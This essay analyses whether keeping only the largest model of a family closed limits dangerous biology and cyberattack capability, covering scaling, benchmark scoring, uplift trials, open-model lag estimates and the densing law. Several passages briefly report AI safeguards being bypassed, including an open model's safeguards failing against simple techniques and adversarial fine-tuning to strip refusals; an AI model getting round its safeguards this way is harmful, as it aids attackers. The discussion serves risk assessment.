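Total parameters predict the order better here because the 30B-A3B model does far better than expected for a model with 3 billion active parameters. That makes sense for a test of knowledge, since a mixture of experts can store facts in all its experts even though it uses few of them at a time. Active parameters might be the better predictor for a test of reasoning. Training also differed a little between sizes, because Alibaba distilled the five smaller models in the table from the larger ones.

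Size perfectly predicts the order of these seven models' scores, but that does not show that the danger threshold lies just below the flagship. If the threshold were 40, only the 235-billion-parameter model would exceed it, and closing the flagship would be the right policy. If it were 35, the 32-billion-parameter model would exceed it too. At 20, five of the seven would exceed it, and at 45, none would. The correlation is 1 wherever the threshold lies, because it depends only on the order of the models.

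A high correlation can also hide an important exception. Alibaba later retrained the 4-billion model, and the new version scored 33.5, higher than the original 14- and 30-billion models. With the new version included, the squared differences by total parameters add up to 6 and the correlation is still 0.89. A regulator who looked only at that correlation would think size a reliable guide, and would miss that a model small enough for a laptop had outscored one more than seven times its size.

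### Sudden or smooth gains

Closing only the largest model would be easier to justify if dangerous abilities appeared suddenly at some size. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that many abilities did appear this way. Small models scored no better than chance on some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, and models above a certain scale did much better. The researchers called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

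Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. When the team gave partial credit for the same outputs, the sudden jumps usually turned into steady improvement.

If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. The middle column below could represent a question with six true-or-false statements, and the last column an attack with 32 steps.

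| Success on one step | All 6 steps | All 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 53% | 3% |
| 95% | 74% | 19% |
| 99% | 94% | 72% |

A steady rise in the first column produces an apparent jump in the last. Three of SecureBio's tests in the Beam comparison use this kind of scoring, giving a model credit only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones. Their scores may therefore exaggerate small differences in underlying knowledge.

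Schaeffer's reply settled much of the dispute about prediction, but it is less reassuring about danger. One bad step can make an attack fail, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. The joint British and American study *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about 60 percent as far as the leading American models, which reached step 28.5. But it finished the whole attack in only one of ten attempts, while the best two closed models finished in six and seven.

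A developer who places a threshold in such a gap between two sizes needs to leave a large safety margin, because a small difference in per-step skill produces the wide gap in final scores. In the table, a published model at 95 percent per step completes the long attack 19 percent of the time, and a flagship at 99 percent completes it 72 percent of the time. Further training that raised the published model to 97 percent per step would double its success rate to 38 percent. Even without that training, an attacker who tried four times would succeed at least once in 58 percent of cases.

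### OpenAI's worst-case study

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how capable gpt-oss could become if a skilled group with millions of dollars to spend on computing adapted it for harm, whereas most tests measure a model as its developer releases it. OpenAI carried out the study before publishing the weights. The study covered biology and cyberattacks, and concentrated on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has 120 billion parameters.

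The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. The adapted gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and trailed it on the rest. The two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 at cyberattack, and specialised training helped little. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, which narrow training did not fix. Web browsing rarely helped either.

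The adapted version was slightly stronger in biology than the open models of the time. OpenAI released the model after concluding that this would add a small amount of new biological capability without much advancing the frontier. It probably overestimated the addition, because it did not adapt the rival open models in the same way. It may instead have underestimated it, since its training data were limited and a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model.

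The study partly supports the premise behind keeping a flagship model closed, which is that outsiders cannot raise a published model to the level of a withheld one. Despite the extra training, gpt-oss stayed below o3 in cyberattack capability, but in biology it came close to o3 and matched it on some tests. The study also compared two different model lines, and o3's size is undisclosed, so the results don't show how much size alone matters.

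In OpenAI's August 2025 study, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3, an open model, completed a 32-step network once, although the two sets of networks are not directly comparable. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, up from 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open model a month before. It never achieved full control of the target on any of the 41, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20. By November, UK AISI was rating the newer open Kimi K3.1 Pro as comparable to Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5. The 2025 finding that gpt-oss added little risk may well have been right, but o3's performance is no longer a useful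 upper limit for what an open model can do.

### Knowledge and real help

A high score on a difficult virology test does not show that an untrained person could use the model's answers to make anything, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to notice when the model is wrong. The best evidence on this comes from trials that give people a task and a model and measure what the people achieve.

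Reflection ran a small trial of this kind before releasing Beam. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous historical virus. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert graded the plans against a scoring guide.

The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and a single Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85 percent of that group's total. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros suggest that most novices got little out of either model, but the trial was far too small to rule out rare successes. One strong plan among ten people is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent, and for a catastrophic weapon even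 the low end of that range would matter. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much either model added.

The result also fits poorly with the knowledge tests, where Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on virology and pathogen work. Chance could easily explain this discrepancy. Refusals could too, since Beam refused 65 percent of high-risk biology requests in another test and Kimi K3 refused at most 36 percent. An attacker who removed Beam's refusals might get more help from it than the participants did.

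Cyber tests come closer to a real attack, because the model has to carry one out, but they leave out much of the difficulty. The network that Kimi K3 completed had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the target. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as finding that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A model's score on such a network is therefore a better guide to what it could do against a small, neglected system than against a well-defended company.

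The tests that come closest to measuring real harm provide the least evidence about the effect of model size. Nobody appears to have published a trial that gives novices several sizes of one family and compares how far they get. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with other developers' models on the simulated network, but not with smaller versions of Kimi K3. There are also no published results from SecureBio's practical virology and pathogen tests across the sizes of one recent family, and OpenAI's worst-case study left out the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. Reflection has begun trials in real laboratories, but they are for models more capable than Beam.

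## How quickly released models catch up with withheld ones

Keeping a flagship model closed limits access to its abilities only until someone releases an equally capable open model. Researchers estimate this delay by finding the older closed model that a new open model matches and counting the months between their releases. Most recent estimates fall between three and ten months for the best open models. For models that run on a single consumer graphics card, the main estimate is six to twelve months.

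### The main estimates

Epoch AI's general estimate uses its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model available and found the last date when no model was significantly better. The lag since that date averaged four months. The gap in score averaged 8 points (90 percent interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

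The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and treated an open model as level with an older one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch had instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. For example, the open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By central estimates it was at least five months behind, but the margin of error is wide enough that it might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro.

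UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the most detailed estimate for cyberattack. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results may slightly underestimate them.

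AISI later compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which it treats as the closed frontier in June, and the results suggested that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

Two other estimates are longer. CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, using 16 benchmarks in five fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch's index and found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model in October 2026.

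| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, best open models since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open models of 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

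In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in ordinary use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. A newer result is consistent with that range. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, takes up about 18 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it fits on such a card. It scored 144.9 on the ECI, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier, in April 2025.

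### Why the estimates differ

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Evaluators have given DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, very different lags.

| Tests | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| UK AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI's five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
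| UK AISI's simulated network | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Developers can train towards public benchmarks, deliberately or not, but not towards tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 on the private ones. Easy tests also hide differences between models. In CAISI's results, V4-Pro scored 90 percent on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78.

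Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag show a similar spread. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found it level on the Artificial Analysis index with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, which was then six months old.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capabilities grew by a month. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time.

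All these figures probably understate how far open models trail the best models in existence. Epoch notes that closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so outsiders compare open models with the best closed ones they can test.

### The densing law

Lag estimates for the best open models put no limit on size, and many of those models are very large. A developer that closes only its largest tier also needs to know how soon a much smaller model will match it. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, offer a way to estimate this. They define a model's capability density as

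density = effective parameters / actual parameters,

where the effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. If a 4-billion-parameter model performs as well as an 8-billion reference model, its density is 2.

To find the effective size, the researchers trained six small reference models and fitted a curve from parameter count to prediction error on the test answers. They fitted a second curve from prediction error to test score, adding stronger existing models because the smallest ones did little better than guessing. Reading the two curves backwards turns any score into a reference size. They did this for 29 open models and plotted the highest density reached by each date. The logarithm of that maximum rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.0073 a day, so it doubled every

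ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days.

A later version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

If density doubles every 3.5 months, a smaller model needs

3.5 × log₂(old size / new size)

months to match a larger one. A flagship with 2 trillion parameters is 16 times as large as a 125-billion-parameter model. Sixteen is four doublings, so the smaller model catches up after 14 months.

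| Size of the new model | Doublings needed | Months to match a 2-trillion model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 | 3.5 |
| 500 billion | 2 | 7 |
| 125 billion | 4 | 14 |
| 31 billion | 6 | 21 |

By this estimate, a developer that always publishes its 125-billion-parameter model and withholds its 2-trillion-parameter flagship will publish a model as capable as each flagship a little over a year later.

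Distillation is one cause of the rise in density, though Xiao and colleagues found that most of the distilled or pruned models they checked were less dense than the originals. Longer training is another cause. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the amount of training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Developers therefore achieve some of the reduction in parameters by using more training compute.

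### How far the law can be trusted

Prices offer a rough check on the doubling time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5 to 10 times a year. A doubling time of 3.5 months would cut the parameters needed by about 11 times a year. If prices exactly followed parameter counts, the doubling time would be 3.6 to 5.2 months, and at 5.2 months the 125-billion-parameter model would need 21 months to catch up. Better chips and competition also lower prices, so the true doubling time could be longer.

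The 14-month calculation also extrapolates the law far beyond its data. The largest reference model had 0.8 billion parameters, a 2,500th of the flagship's size. The law describes the densest models of their time, and very large models are often less dense. Llama 3.1 405B was less dense than some much smaller models, and a small model catches up sooner with a flagship of low density. Xiao and colleagues also tested only base models, which lack the later training that now produces much of a model's skill at reasoning and using tools. They concede that some developers had put material resembling the tests into pretraining, which inflates density.

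For safety, the choice of benchmarks matters most. The law is based on five tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, none of which measures whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Dangerous abilities could spread to small models faster or slower than the tested skills do.

Released models seem to catch up much more slowly on rare facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts a model must have stored, such as the year an obscure institution was founded. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The densing law predicted 1.29 points a month. Over 14 months, the measured rate gives a gain of about 2 points, compared with 18 at the predicted rate. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted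 these scores better than active parameter count.

After 14 months, a 125-billion-parameter model might therefore reason as well as the old flagship but know far fewer obscure facts. As with distillation, this gap would give only limited protection, because users can look up many of the missing facts.

Cyberattack ability depends more on skills that developers can train. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of its tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer. Irregular attributes the remaining gap mainly to reliability over long operations, rather than to basic security knowledge. This shows an open model catching up, but Kimi K3 is far too large to run on a consumer graphics card, so it isn't evidence that small models are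 catching up. Nobody appears to have fitted a densing law to tests of dangerous capability.

### Smaller models that caught up

Meta published Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, less than five months after Llama 3.1 405B, and said it performed about as well. In Meta's own comparison, the smaller model did better in mathematics and worse on broad tests of knowledge, as Li's results would predict.

Alibaba's closed flagship of September 2025, the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max, scored 144.9 on Epoch's index. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released five months later, got the same score. It is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 series. The match is inexact because Qwen3-Max's uncertainty range runs from 139.8 to 159.4. Epoch also tested a version of Qwen3-Max that answers without long reasoning.

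Open models soon matched the scores Meta published for Behemoth in April 2025, 95.0 percent on MATH-500 and 73.7 percent on GPQA Diamond. By DeepSeek's figures, its open R1 model had already scored 97.3 on MATH-500 in January, and an update in late May scored 81.0 on GPQA Diamond. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is a fairer comparison because, like Behemoth and unlike R1, it answered without long reasoning. By Moonshot's figures, it passed both scores in July 2025 with half of Behemoth's total parameters. On these two tests, then, keeping Behemoth closed withheld its level of performance from the public for at most about three months. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, passed the GPQA Diamond score in April 2026.

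| Larger model | Smaller open model | Size ratio | Months predicted by the law | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 9 | Under 5 |
| Qwen3-Max | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 29 | 17 | 5 |
| Behemoth (GPQA Diamond only) | Gemma 4 31B | 64 | 21 | 12 |

All three smaller models arrived earlier than the law predicts. Better post-training and the low density of some flagships probably explain much of this. People also noticed these cases because the small model did well, so they show how fast catching up can be but are weak evidence of the average pace.

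A model can also catch up without changing size. Z.ai, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so any team with enough chips, data and skill could have begun the same work that summer.

### How much time one flagship buys

The lag estimates compare the best closed model in the world with the best open one. Withholding a flagship delays the open availability of comparable capabilities only if the flagship is ahead of every open model, and many flagships are not. The table compares four closed models with Kimi K2.6, using Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026. The last column assumes that open models improve by 14 points a year, the rate at which Epoch finds the frontier has advanced since September 2024.

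| Closed model | ECI | Lead over Kimi K2.6 | Time bought from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 159.4 | 7.8 | About 7 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 156.6 | 5.0 | About 4 months |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 155.1 | 3.5 | 3 months |
| Qwen3.6-Max preview (Alibaba) | 150.2 | −1.4 | None |

These scores are rough, each with an uncertainty range about ten points wide. They also measure general ability, and two models can be level overall while one is ahead in biology. But Alibaba previewed Qwen3.6-Max on the day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, so by this measure keeping Qwen3.6-Max closed did not delay the release of a similarly capable model, and publishing it would have added little risk.

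### What the time is worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic used it that way in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model could now also build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

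Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Barry's index suggests a somewhat longer head start. A lag of 6 to 7 months puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Suppose defenders know of 10,000 flaws and can fix 1,500 a month. If attackers get an equal model after a four-month lag, 4,000 flaws will still be unrepaired, but after a seven-month lag, none will be. If defenders can fix only 500 a month, 6,500 will remain even after seven months.

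Security fixes also have to reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could work out an attack on the Firefox browser from fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered, for about $1,000 in computing. Any given delay before released models catch up would therefore help defenders more if updates were delivered faster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities by October and expects it to take a long time to level off. If so, a lag of a few months is too short for defenders to finish their work.

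Closed models also improve during the delay, so defenders with access to the newest ones can stay several months ahead of attackers who rely on open models. This lead does not help when the danger depends on an absolute level of ability. If a closed model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a constant lag only postpones when anyone can download an equally capable one.

A lag of months matters a great deal when abilities rise this fast, though critics of withholding sometimes treat it as trivial. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4-Pro, a model released the same month. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026 alone, and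 a delay that covers such a jump could give defenders time to prepare.

A developer that keeps its flagship closed for safety should therefore plan for the closure to stop working. It can give defenders access from the first day, as Anthropic did, and compare the flagship's dangerous abilities with those of each strong new open model to check whether the closure still protects anyone. It should also put its next small model through the same tests as the flagship, because under the densing law a model one-sixteenth the size may match the flagship's general ability in little more than a year.
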